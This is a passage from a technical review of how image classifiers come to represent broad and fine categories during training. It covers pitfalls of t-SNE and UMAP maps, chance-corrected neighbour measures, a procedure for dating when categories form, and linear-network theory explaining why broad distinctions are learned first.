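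*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves a similar result for t-SNE. t-SNE sets the affinity between two points at distance $d$ to $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, divided by the sum of this quantity over all other points. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the affinities stay the same. A large constant also makes all the distances nearly equal. So for any clustered data set, there is another with an arbitrarily small silhouette score for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps.

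Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from that of the original data, although the impostor's clusters were much weaker. Its UMAP map also showed clear clusters, but in different places. This makes sense because they added their constant to the squared distances, and a constant leaves UMAP's result unchanged only when it is added to the distances themselves.

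The order of each point's neighbours was the same in both data sets. Comparing checkpoints by neighbour order is therefore safer than comparing them by how their maps look, although neither measures how strong a grouping is.

Maps are especially unstable when all the distances between points are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Depending on the change, both t-SNE and UMAP produced very different pictures.

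A classifier can come close to this condition at the start and end of training. In an untrained network, images with different labels have nearly uncorrelated losses, so their loss-kernel distances are all close to 1. Late in training, neural collapse pushes the class averages towards equal spacing. Malashin and colleagues found that a map of class averages still showed WordNet groups at the last epoch, but UMAP could produce such groups even if the distances differed only slightly. The few outliers on the step-0 map by Adam and colleagues are also hard to interpret without repeated runs.

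However, Bergam and colleagues chose their changes deliberately, and random noise usually produces maps with less structure. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 random points from a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions, the map showed clear clumps at a perplexity of 2 but a fairly even cloud at 30. The nearly blank map at step 0 is what we would expect from noise at a moderate neighbour count.

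### Starting positions

The program can only improve the layout it starts from, so the starting positions affect the result. Kobak and Linderman (2021) showed this in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* by running t-SNE and UMAP on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. When started from random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both recovered the circle when they started from a rough layout computed from the data.

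They then compared the two kinds of start on three large collections of single cells. The table gives the range of results across them. The first column of numbers is the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. The second shows how closely a map of a random subsample matches the map of the full data set.

| Program and start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
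| UMAP, computed start | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random start | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| t-SNE, computed start | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| t-SNE, random start | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |

In one UMAP map with a random start, a single type of immune cell ended up in several places. If dogs were scattered like this on a checkpoint's map, a viewer might conclude that the network had not yet grouped them. UMAP's usual computed start makes this less likely. But even the best correlation in the table, 0.70, means a straight-line fit accounts for only about half of the variation in distances.

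Kobak and Linderman also found that UMAP produces denser clusters than t-SNE, with more white space between them. Someone who dates a category's appearance by the first visible gap would therefore tend to date it earlier with UMAP than with t-SNE, even if both programs received the same distances.

### The case for the maps

Researchers disagree about how much these distortions matter. Chari and Pachter argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable tools for exploring data. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter found that maps of single-cell data are highly distorted and often misrepresent both neighbours and clusters. Bergam and colleagues also cite a 2026 theorem that any method of drawing data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

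Defenders of the maps can reply that the clusters they show usually exist in the data. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) states that t-SNE and UMAP are generally recognised as the most successful methods for showing clustered data. Researchers have also proved that t-SNE gives each cluster in the data its own cluster on the map, provided the clusters are well separated and roughly round.

The insensitivity to added constants also has a benefit. If each of the $p$ numbers in a representation contains independent noise with variance $s^2$, the noise adds about $2ps^2$ to every squared distance. When $p$ is large, this constant can be much larger than the real differences, but a method that ignores it can still find them. In an example from Bergam and colleagues with two clusters, the distances became nearly equal as the number of dimensions increased from 250 to 4,000, but the t-SNE map looked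 much the same. They accept that the property may be useful for filtering out noise.

Wattenberg and colleagues also found that repeated runs gave the same overall shape for most of their examples. For points along a knotted curve, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave several different pictures, but five runs at a perplexity of 50 gave practically identical ones.

If a cluster of dogs appears across several seeds and neighbour counts, dogs are probably near each other in the data, but the map is a poor guide to how strongly the network groups them. The absence of a cluster is also weaker evidence than its presence. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2021) on real data sets that have clear clusters but look unclustered on t-SNE maps, even after reasonable tuning. This affects dating because the date depends as much on the last map without a cluster as on the first map with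 one.

### Lining up maps from different checkpoints

Maps from different checkpoints are also difficult to compare. UMAP's objective depends only on the distances between points on the map, so rotating or flipping the whole map doesn't affect it. A cluster of dogs might be on the left at one checkpoint and on the right at the next without any change in the network. Rotating one map to match another corrects its orientation, but not clusters that have swapped places.

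Adam and colleagues use the same UMAP settings for all five checkpoints but don't describe aligning the maps. Using the same settings doesn't align them by itself, because UMAP computes each starting layout from that checkpoint's own graph. Viewers can compare which images are grouped together at each checkpoint, but the direction or distance a group seems to move between maps has no clear meaning.

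Several methods make positions more comparable, each at a cost:

| Method | How it connects the checkpoints | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting each map from the last | Each image begins at its previous position | Old gaps and tears can persist |
| Dynamic t-SNE | Fits all the t-SNE maps together and penalises movement of the same image between them | Sudden changes look gradual |
| Aligned-UMAP | Does this for UMAP, with each map tied to several before and after it | Changes can spread over several maps |
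| M-PHATE | Builds one graph for all checkpoints, with links from each item to itself at other times | Similarity at one checkpoint mixes with continuity over time |
| Fixed linear axes | Projects every checkpoint onto the same directions | Two axes show little of a large representation |

Starting each map from the previous one is the simplest method, but each layout then depends on the earlier ones. If a group begins in two pieces, the forces between distant pieces may be too weak to reunite them, much as UMAP failed to repair the tears in Kobak and Linderman's circle. To check for this, one can draw the series twice, forwards from the first checkpoint and backwards from the last. If dogs separate between the same two checkpoints both times, the starting positions are probably not the cause.

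Dynamic t-SNE and Aligned-UMAP avoid this dependence on direction by fitting the whole series at once. In simplified form, they minimise

$$\sum_t C_t(Y_t)+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\lVert y_i^{(t+1)}-y_i^{(t)}\rVert^2,$$

where $Y_t$ is the map of checkpoint $t$, $C_t$ is its usual objective and $y_i^{(t)}$ is the position of image $i$ on it. With $\lambda=0$ the maps are independent, and with a very large $\lambda$ they are all the same.

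The penalty can make a sudden change look continuous. Suppose the best position for a group along one axis is 0 at the first three checkpoints and 1 at the next three. If each map's objective grows with the square of the distance from the best position, and $\lambda=1$, the fitted positions are 0.06, 0.11, 0.28, 0.72, 0.89 and 0.94. The group appears to start moving at the first checkpoint, although the network didn't change until after the third. An early checkpoint's map contains information from later checkpoints, so it can't be used to date anything reliably. An ordinary penalty also treats all intervals between checkpoints alike, whether they are 678 or 2,008 steps long.

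M-PHATE carries a similar risk because its graph includes links across time. It was developed to follow a network's hidden units through training, so using it for images changes what the points represent. With 10,000 images and five checkpoints, the graph would have 50,000 points.

Fixed linear axes don't smooth anything, since an image's position at one checkpoint depends only on its representation at that checkpoint. A gap along such an axis is a real difference in the representation. But axes taken from the final network, like those of Chen and Bonner, can miss distinctions that later training removed. Fixed axes are also hard to use with the loss kernel, because it describes each image by its losses under random disturbances, and the sampler draws new disturbances at each checkpoint.

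These methods are useful for following a group of images through training. To date a change, it is better to calculate a number separately for each checkpoint, because smoothing across checkpoints can make the change appear earlier or later than it happened.

### From first appearance to a date

Even a series of perfect maps can only place an event between two checkpoints. In the series by Adam and colleagues, dogs form a cluster at step 1,388 but not at step 710. If the maps are right, the cluster appeared somewhere in those 678 steps. The rough gradient from animals to things appeared between steps 0 and 710. The two events could therefore be more than 1,300 steps apart, or only 10 steps apart, at steps 705 and 715, for example.

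The later maps are even further apart. Many smaller groups are first distinct in the map at step 3,290, but each could have formed at any point in the previous 1,902 steps, so the maps don't show the order in which they formed.

A change in neighbours can also be measurable before a cluster is visible. With 10,000 images and 30 neighbours each, there are 300,000 neighbour pairs. Even if each image counts as only one observation, a rise from 44% to 46% in the share of neighbours on the same side of the taxonomy is about four standard errors. A rise that small would probably be invisible on a map.

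A cluster can also appear on a map before the average share of same-category neighbours reaches a given threshold. Suppose a sample has 1,180 dog images. For 200 of them, 90% of their neighbours are dogs. For the other 980, the share is 11.8%, as expected by chance. The 200 could easily form an island on the map, but the average over all dog images would be only 25%. A viewer would take the island for the dog cluster while most of the dog images were still scattered elsewhere.

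Colour makes such an island easier to see. Adam and colleagues colour each image on their main map by its class's position in the ImageNet hierarchy, so related classes have similar hues. The maps by Malashin and colleagues also take their colours from WordNet. These colours help viewers find known groups, but they also encourage them to look for the taxonomy. Groups based on background or camera angle would contain many colours and be easy to miss.

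A simple test is to show a viewer 20 copies of one map, 19 of them with the colours shuffled among the classes. If the real colouring has no more structure than the shuffled ones, the viewer has a 5% chance of picking it out. Repeating this for each checkpoint, with viewers who don't know the order of the maps, would show when the pattern first becomes visible without relying on the judgement of someone who expects it.

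### Correcting neighbour agreement for chance

Counting neighbours does not depend on the layout, but the size of a category affects its lift. In the broad division into artifacts, animals and others, two random images belong to the same group 43.7% of the time. If 60% of neighbours share a group at some checkpoint, the lift is 60/43.7, or 1.37.

The 118 dog breeds make up 11.8% of the images. If 37% of the neighbours of dog images are dogs, the lift is 37/11.8, or about 3.1. This makes dogs appear far ahead of the broad division, but much of the difference comes from their smaller share of the images.

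A better comparison is the share of the possible improvement over chance,

$$q=\frac{p-b}{1-b},$$

where $p$ is the observed agreement and $b$ is the agreement expected by chance. This gives 0.29 for both the broad division and the dogs. One way to understand $q$ is to imagine that the network picks a share $q$ of the neighbours from the right group and the rest at random. The total agreement is then $q+(1-q)b$, and solving for $q$ gives the formula above. Malashin and colleagues correct classification accuracy for guessing by the same reasoning.

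The correction doesn't settle every comparison. The odds of agreement are 1.9 times the chance odds for the broad division and 4.4 times for the dogs, so by that measure the dogs are ahead again. Researchers therefore need to choose the measure before looking at the order it produces.

Very small groups need a further adjustment. If a group contains two classes and the researcher leaves out neighbours with the same label, as on the loss-kernel maps, each image in a sample of 10,000 has only about ten possible neighbours in its group. With 30 neighbours, agreement then can't exceed a third, so the highest possible agreement should replace the 1 in the denominator.

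Agreement at one level of the taxonomy also affects the agreement measured at other levels. Suppose the neighbours of dog images are 37% dogs, 20% other animals and 43% everything else. Animals then make up 57% of the neighbours, well above the 40% expected by chance, but dogs account for all of the excess. Among the neighbours that aren't dogs, 20 out of 63, or 32%, are animals. Chance predicts the same share, because 280 of the 882 classes that aren't dogs are animals. The network has grouped dogs together, but it hasn't placed them closer to other animals than to non-animals, so the 57% isn't evidence of a broad animal category.

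Leakage also works in the other direction, from a broad category to a finer one within it. If a network separated animals perfectly from everything else but didn't distinguish between animals, about 30% of a dog's neighbours would be dogs, because 118 of the 398 animal classes are dog breeds. The lift for dogs would be 2.5 and $q$ would be 0.20, even though the network had no category of dogs.

To test directly whether "animal" came before "dog" in the network that Adam and colleagues mapped, a researcher needs to measure the two categories separately. For "animal", this means finding the share of a dog's non-dog neighbours that are animals and comparing it with 32%. For "dog", it means finding the share of a dog's animal neighbours that are dogs and comparing it with 30%. Neither share can rise simply because the other category has formed.

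### A procedure for dating a category

The following procedure would give firmer dates than maps alone, with the maps as illustrations.

1. **Count neighbours in the original space.** At each checkpoint, find the 30 nearest neighbours of every image from the representations or loss correlations themselves, without any embedding. Then calculate $q$ for each level of the taxonomy, including the separate counts for dogs and other animals. Doimo's neighbour counts for ResNet-152 show that this is practical. They give a $q$ of about 0.8 for animals and objects after one epoch. Measuring distances as well as neighbour order would show how strong each grouping is.

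2. **Compare with shuffled taxonomies.** Keep the shape of the tree but assign the classes to its leaves at random, then repeat the count, perhaps 1,000 times. This gives the right baseline for each group size and automatically allows for omitted same-label pairs. It also shows how much the result depends on a few images. Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. If an image like that appears in thousands of neighbour lists, its own class can shift the whole average, and the shuffled results will vary more as a consequence. For dogs, shuffling only the animal classes tests whether they stand out from other animals.

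3. **Save many checkpoints early.** If each checkpoint comes 10% later than the last, about 67 of them cover steps 10 to 5,298, and every date has an uncertainty of about 10%. The intervals between the last four maps by Adam and colleagues correspond to increases of 61% to 137%. Counting neighbours from representations takes only one pass over the images for each checkpoint. Loss kernels cost far more, about 12 GPU-hours each, or 800 for the whole series. A researcher could save all the weights but calculate kernels only where they are needed, by repeatedly halving the interval in which a category appears. Three more kernels between steps 710 and 1,388 would narrow it to about 10%. This shortcut assumes that agreement doesn't fall below the threshold again after crossing it, which the reversal that Ciceri and colleagues observed makes less certain.

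4. **Repeat the training.** Each run should have different starting weights and a different order of images, since Fröhlich and colleagues found that the order affects early confusions. For loss kernels, repeating the sampler on the same checkpoint would separate sampling noise from differences between networks. The most useful comparison is between two categories within the same run. If either were equally likely to form first, all five of five runs would show the predicted order only about 3% of the time. Any maps should also use several seeds and neighbour counts.

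5. **Fix the threshold in advance.** One could say that a category has formed when $q$ reaches 0.25 and stays there for two checkpoints. A threshold relative to the final value can give a different order. If $q$ eventually reaches 0.9 for animals and 0.5 for dogs, half of the final value is 0.45 for animals but only 0.25 for dogs, which favours an early date for dogs. The threshold also has to be higher than chance would produce anywhere in the series. With 67 checkpoints and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, a meaningless group would pass the test more than three times on average. To avoid this, the researcher can record the highest $q$ that each shuffled taxonomy reaches at any checkpoint and set the threshold above 95% of those values. The date is then the interval between the last checkpoint below the threshold and the first one above it.

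## Theory of why broad distinctions come first

Errors, neighbour counts and maps all show that animals separate from artifacts early, but not why. The most complete explanation comes from Saxe and colleagues, who studied a network simple enough that its learning equations can be solved exactly. That network learns distinctions faster when they account for more of the variation in the training data. Broad distinctions usually come first because they involve many items and properties, but the network can sometimes learn a fine distinction before a broad one.

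### A two-layer linear network

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The input $\mathbf x$ is one-hot, so it identifies the canary without encoding its similarity to other items, such as a salmon. The weight matrix $W_1$ turns the input into a hidden representation, $\mathbf h = W_1\mathbf x$, and $W_2$ turns that into predictions, $\hat{\mathbf y} = W_2W_1\mathbf x$. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

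The product $W_2W_1$ is itself a matrix, so a single matrix could compute anything the two compute, and the second layer changes only how the network learns.

Learning depends on the correlations between items and properties, which form a matrix $\Sigma$ with one row per property and one column per item. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent pieces called modes:

$$\Sigma=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,\mathbf u^\alpha\mathbf v^{\alpha\top}.$$

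Each mode links a pattern over items, $\mathbf v^\alpha$, with a pattern over properties, $\mathbf u^\alpha$. In the mode that separates animals from plants, $\mathbf v^\alpha$ is positive for animals and negative for plants, and $\mathbf u^\alpha$ is positive for "can move" and negative for "has roots". The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the link.

If the weights start out small and random, the modes grow almost independently of each other. Let $a$ be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, which starts near 0 and ends at $s$. Saxe and colleagues show that

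$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The factor $s-a$ is what the network still has to learn. The factor $a$ is there because of the two layers: a change in one layer affects the predictions only to the extent that the other layer already carries the mode. Each mode therefore starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, following the S-shaped curve

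$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. Growing from a small value $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ takes about

$$\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode that is twice as strong takes little more than half the time.

A network with a single weight matrix has no factor of $a$. Its modes follow

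$$b(t)=s\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)+b_0\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

and they all cover the same fraction of their remaining distance in the same time, whatever their strength. On this task, such a network learns broad and fine distinctions together.

### Four items and seven properties

The canary, salmon, oak and rose make a small enough example to work through by hand:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
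|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues give a simple rule for the strengths in a regular tree like this one. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant, so the counts are 3, 2, 1 and 1. Adding the counts for the two animals, subtracting those for the two plants and taking the square root gives the strength of the animal–plant mode, $\sqrt{(3+2)-(1+1)}=\sqrt3$. The canary–salmon mode has strength $\sqrt{3-2}=1$, and the mode common to all four items has strength $\sqrt{3+2+1+1}=\sqrt7$.

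The next table uses these strengths to calculate when each mode reaches half its final value, from a start of 0.01.

| Mode | Strength | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | $1.05\tau$ | $0.69\tau$ |
| Animals and plants | 1.73 | $1.49\tau$ | $0.69\tau$ |
| Canary and salmon | 1 | $2.30\tau$ | $0.68\tau$ |
| Oak and rose | 1 | $2.30\tau$ | $0.68\tau$ |

With two layers, the network separates animals from plants well before it separates the two animals or the two plants. Starting from a smaller value widens the gap. With a starting value of 0.0001, the animal–plant mode is about $1.79\tau$ ahead of the finer modes, compared with $0.81\tau$ with the value used here.

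The same solution gives the distances in the hidden layer, where the position of item $i$ along mode $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v_i^\alpha$. At the start, the canary is equally far from the salmon and the oak. When the animal–plant mode is half grown, the canary is 1.77 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. This ratio falls to 1.17 by the end of training. The broad division therefore stands out most in the middle of training, although the distance between animals and plants never shrinks.

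The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. The network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.30 at $1.8\tau$ and then falls back to 0. At that peak, the network has learned that the salmon is an animal but not how it differs from the canary. Saxe and colleagues call such mistakes illusory correlations and prove that a one-layer network never makes them on this kind of task.

This example has a tidy hierarchy by design. To test the result more generally, Saxe and colleagues generated properties at random on a tree. Each property starts at the root as present or absent and passes down to the items, with a small chance of flipping along every branch. Items that branched apart recently therefore match on more properties. Saxe and colleagues prove that, for this process, the modes get weaker at each level down the tree. With eight items on a tree that divides in two at each level,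 and a 15% chance of flipping, the modes for the three levels of division, from broadest to finest, have strengths in the ratio 1 to 0.82 to 0.58.

### When a fine distinction comes first

In these equations, the network learns strong modes first, regardless of their level in a taxonomy. It therefore learns broad distinctions first only when they have the strongest modes.

A mode is stronger when it contains more items. If $n$ items share a property and no other property overlaps with it, the strength of its mode is $\sqrt n$. With $m$ such properties, it is $\sqrt{nm}$. A network can therefore learn a large group deep in the tree before a small group near the top.

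ImageNet has many groups of very unequal size. In the table below, each group has a single shared property and is treated separately, again with a starting value of 0.01.

| Group | ImageNet classes | Strength | Time to half its final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 398 | 19.9 | $0.19\tau$ |
| Dogs | 118 | 10.9 | $0.32\tau$ |
| Invertebrates | 61 | 7.8 | $0.43\tau$ |
| Fungi | 7 | 2.6 | $1.05\tau$ |
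| People | 3 | 1.7 | $1.49\tau$ |

Fungi and people are at the top level of the simplified WordNet tree that Malashin and colleagues used, while dogs are a subgroup of animals. The theory still predicts that the network will learn dogs well before either. The dog property overlaps with the animal property, which weakens the dog mode a little, but dogs remain well ahead of fungi. If the network has to learn one property that all animals have and one that all dogs have, the animal mode has a strength of 21.0 and the dog mode 8.7.

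The dog cluster that appears early on the loss-kernel maps by Adam and colleagues may therefore reflect the number of breeds in ImageNet rather than the breadth of the category. But dogs also resemble each other, and in the theory both resemblance and the number of classes strengthen a mode. Twenty classes that share six properties would have a mode about as strong as 118 classes that share one.

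Training on a version of ImageNet with only seven dog breeds would help separate these explanations. If each breed kept its usual number of images, the strength of the dog mode should fall by a factor of about four, and dogs should form a group considerably later. If dogs still grouped together just as early, the number of breeds could not be the main reason.

Size also determines whether a network can find a category among irrelevant properties at all. Suppose a category has $K_o$ of $N_o$ items and $K_f$ of $N_f$ properties. Its members have those properties with probability $p$, and every other combination of item and property occurs with probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of the category as

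$$\mathcal C=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

and show that, in large data sets, a linear network learns nothing of the category unless $\mathcal C$ exceeds 1. For example, take 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with $p=1$ and $q=0.5$. A category of 118 items would need only 11 properties in common to pass the threshold, while a category of three would need 422.

Random superclasses also fit this account. Their members have no particular properties in common, so the superclasses have no strong mode of their own, and the network should not learn them before the individual classes. The accuracy curves of Malashin and colleagues agree with this.

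Modes can also cut across the taxonomy. Saxe and colleagues add the property "brightly coloured" to the example and give it to the canary and the rose. The animal–plant mode keeps its strength of $\sqrt3$, but the next strongest mode, at 1.36, now separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak. With five such properties, this mode would be stronger than the animal–plant mode, and the network would learn it first. In photographs, backgrounds and lighting could have the same effect, so a network could group images by grass or water before it groups them by kind of animal.

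Finally, a network can learn a middle level before a broad one if the middle-level categories have opposite properties. Suppose there are eight items: two birds, two fish and four plants. A bird has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other bird, −0.3 with each fish and 0 with each plant. The rule for regular trees gives the animal–plant mode a strength of $\sqrt{1+0.6-0.6}=1$, and the bird–fish mode a strength of $\sqrt{1.6+0.6}$, or about 1.48. The network would then distinguish birds from fish before animals from plants. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this may be why people in some experiments learn middle-level categories such as "bird" first.

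### Correlated images and one-hot labels

An image classifier has the opposite arrangement, with inputs that resemble each other and one-hot labels that don't overlap. If the inputs were one-hot too, every mode would have the same strength and the network would learn all its classes at once. Any broad-to-fine order must therefore come from similarities among the images.

Reversing the example shows that this can work. Suppose the network receives the list of an item's properties and has to name the item. The correlation matrix is the old one turned on its side, so the modes have the same strengths as before. But the inputs are now correlated, which changes the equations. If $r$ is the share of a mode that the network has learned, from 0 to 1, the two kinds of network follow

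$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt}=2s\,r(1-r)\quad\text{(two layers)},\qquad \tau\frac{dr}{dt}=s^2(1-r)\quad\text{(one layer)}.$$

With two layers and the same starting weights, the network has half learned the animal–plant mode at $1.17\tau$ and the finer modes at $2.30\tau$. With one layer, starting from zero, the times are $0.23\tau$ and $0.69\tau$. The broad distinction still comes first, so the order doesn't require a second layer. It doesn't require small starting weights either, because the rate at which the one-layer network learns a mode doesn't depend on the mode's starting value.

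This makes it more plausible that the theory applies to image classifiers, but a photograph doesn't come as a list of properties. Doimo and colleagues found that ImageNet pictures, when compared by their raw pixels, mainly divide into light and dark ones. A classifier has to build features such as fur or wheels before the correlations among them can separate animals from artifacts, and a linear network can't build such features. Classifiers also use the cross-entropy loss, while the theory's equations use squared error.

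The linear model doesn't reproduce the end of training either. Under neural collapse, the distances between classes would all be equal, but in the reversed task the two-layer network finishes with the canary still closer to the salmon (1.41) than to the oak (1.65).

### Shared attributes that appear and fade

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied a case with one-hot labels in which both stages occur. They were interested in language models, which learn a great deal about meaning even though almost every long passage in the training text is followed by only one distinct next word. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on invented languages whose structure they knew exactly.

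In the simplest language, each input has three parts: a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The label combines the colour and shape, so the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". There are eight labels and 800 inputs. The network gets no information from the labels that "red circle" and "red square" are both red. The unique numbers allow the network to memorise every input separately.

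At each epoch, Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity of every pair of the 800 inputs as the dot product of their last-layer representations. They correlated these similarities with two predictions. In the attribute prediction, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share, from 0 to 2. In the label prediction, it is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise, as in neural collapse.

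The correlation with shared attributes rose early, came close to 1 in some models, and then declined. The correlation with the labels increased throughout training. At epoch 30, the largest model's similarities clearly followed the shared attributes, but by epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened and the model mainly distinguished same-label pairs from all others.

The attribute correlation needs a baseline, because two inputs with the same label always share both attributes. In this language, even a fully collapsed network would have a correlation of 0.71 with the attribute prediction, so a high score by itself is weak evidence that the network represents colour and shape. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Early in training, pairs that shared an attribute became more similar than pairs that didn't, and the difference shrank later.

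The order also doesn't result from a shortage of capacity. In this experiment, the largest models, which had the most room to keep related inputs apart, followed the attributes most closely early on and came closest to collapse at the end.

### Why the attributes come first

To explain the early stage, Zhao and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one hidden layer and no attention. It has a learned vector for each number, colour and shape. To represent an input, the model adds the three corresponding vectors and rescales the sum to length 1. A linear classifier then predicts the label.

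Each step trains the vector for a feature on every input that has that feature. With $m$ inputs per label, that is $4m$ inputs for "red", $2m$ for "circle" and only one for each number.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the first training step. They fix the classifier's weights at equal spacing and assume that the initial predictions are nearly uniform, that all representations have about the same length before rescaling, and that none is aligned with its label yet. The change in the representations is then approximately proportional to

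$$W\left(I+mB^\top B\right),$$

where $W$ contains the classifier's weights and $B$ lists which attributes belong to which label. In the eight-label example, this matrix stretches the difference between colours by $1+4m$, differences between shapes by $1+2m$, and whatever is specific to a combination of the two by 1. With five inputs per label, the factors are 21, 11 and 1.

This is close to the "strong modes first" rule, except that the labels are now one-hot and the shared structure is in the inputs. It also supports Malashin and colleagues' suggestion that networks learn broad categories early because features shared by many classes get more training. According to the factors, colour should develop before shape, because four labels share each colour and only two share each shape. The attribute correlation can't test this prediction because it counts colour and shape together.

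A second theorem covers the end of training. Every input has its own number, so training can move each representation anywhere by changing the vector for that number. A representation of fixed length has the lowest loss when it points in the same direction as the weights for its label. Those weights are equally spaced, so the representations become equally spaced too, and the similarity between red circles and red squares disappears.

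Zhao and colleagues find that if the representations in this model aren't rescaled to length 1, they keep their shared structure even after training has converged, as in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues. Papyan and colleagues found neural collapse in convolutional networks that don't do this rescaling, so other parts of training must also be able to remove the shared structure.

The two theorems cover only the first and last steps of training, and the second assumes that training finds the best possible solution. For the steps in between, Zhao and colleagues rely on simulations of the simple model with 40 inputs. In these simulations too, the attribute structure appeared and then gave way to equal spacing, whether the classifier weights were fixed or trained.

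### From invented languages to photographs

Collapse was less complete in the study's other two languages, which are more complicated. In one, the label depends on the category of a subject and the category of a verb, with ten of each, and some verb categories are much more common than others. The representations matched the shared categories at epoch 30 but still had some structure beyond the labels at epoch 10,000.

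In the other task, the label depends on a word whose position is determined by the sentence's grammatical tree. The shared categories took longer to appear, and traces of them were still visible at the end, especially in narrow models. The narrowest model had only eight numbers per representation for 16 labels, which is too few to make all the labels equally distant at the widest possible angle. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has a similar limit, with 512 numbers in its penultimate layer for 1,000 classes, so it could never reach complete collapse.

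Photographs pose a harder problem than any of these languages because a classifier has to learn to detect fur from pixels, whereas the word "dark red" is a separate symbol from the start. Colour and shape also cross each other in the simplest language instead of forming a tree. The experiment therefore shows shared attributes developing before exact labels, but not a sequence of levels such as animal, dog and breed. Image classifiers do seem to go through similar stages, though. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* finds in its experiments that the structure of the inputs affects their representations early in training and the labels affect them later.

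### Whether the order depends on the learning rule

All these networks learn by gradient descent or a close variant. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) tested whether other learning rules produce the same broad-to-fine order in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*. They trained two-layer linear networks to predict 15 properties of eight animals and plants from one-hot inputs, and varied two settings of the learning rule.

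The first setting, $\gamma$, is the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer. With input $\mathbf x$ and output $\hat{\mathbf y}$, the hidden layer's activity after feedback is

$$\mathbf h=W_1\mathbf x+\gamma W_2^\top\hat{\mathbf y}.$$

The second, $\eta$, is the amount of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, whether or not this reduces the error. Ordinary gradient descent is the case where $\eta$ is zero and $\gamma$ is vanishingly small.

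For each rule, Cao and colleagues measured when each level of the hierarchy reached 5% of its final strength, and averaged the delays between successive levels. Gradient descent and nearby rules learned broad levels first, with clear delays between levels. Strong Hebbian learning and strongly negative feedback produced no clear delays. At $\gamma=-1$, where the rule resembles predictive coding, a theory of the brain, the network learned every level except the finest at about the same time.

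Most of these rules still brought the training error to zero, so a network can learn all the categories without learning them from broad to fine. At one stage of training, one combination even favored fine distinctions, such as oak versus pine. It used positive feedback and a very small amount of anti-Hebbian learning, which weakens connections between units that are active together.

Strong Hebbian learning probably removes the order because the inputs are one-hot. The Hebbian rule adjusts the first layer to patterns in the inputs, and one-hot inputs have none. Only the second layer then learns the properties, so the network behaves much like one with a single layer. Cao and colleagues note that its learning curves resemble those of shallow networks. They say that Hebbian learning could still produce a broad-to-fine order when the inputs are hierarchical, as photographs are.

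The image classifiers studied were trained with gradient descent or its variants, well within the conditions where the broad-to-fine order is clearest. Zhao and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, and the shared attributes still came first. Cao and colleagues leave second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss, for future work. These methods would be a more demanding test because they tend to speed up learning in directions where ordinary gradient descent is slow, which could reduce how far the strong modes are learned ahead of the weak ones.

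## Experiments that change the labels or the training

Researchers have changed the labels, removed them, or given the network broad categories to learn directly, to try to answer two questions that watching ordinary training can't. The first is whether the broad-to-fine order comes from the pictures or from the labels. The second is whether a network needs the broad groups in order to learn the fine ones, or just happens to learn them first.

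### Merging and splitting the classes of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained networks on two altered versions of it. For the coarse version, they merged the classes into five pairs by their position in the dataset's list: aeroplane with dog, car with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. Four of the five new labels therefore combine an animal with a vehicle. For the fine version, they split each class into two labels by assigning each image to one of them at random, which made 20 labels with no visible difference between the two halves of a class.

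They then measured the average squared distance between the last-layer representations of each pair of original classes,

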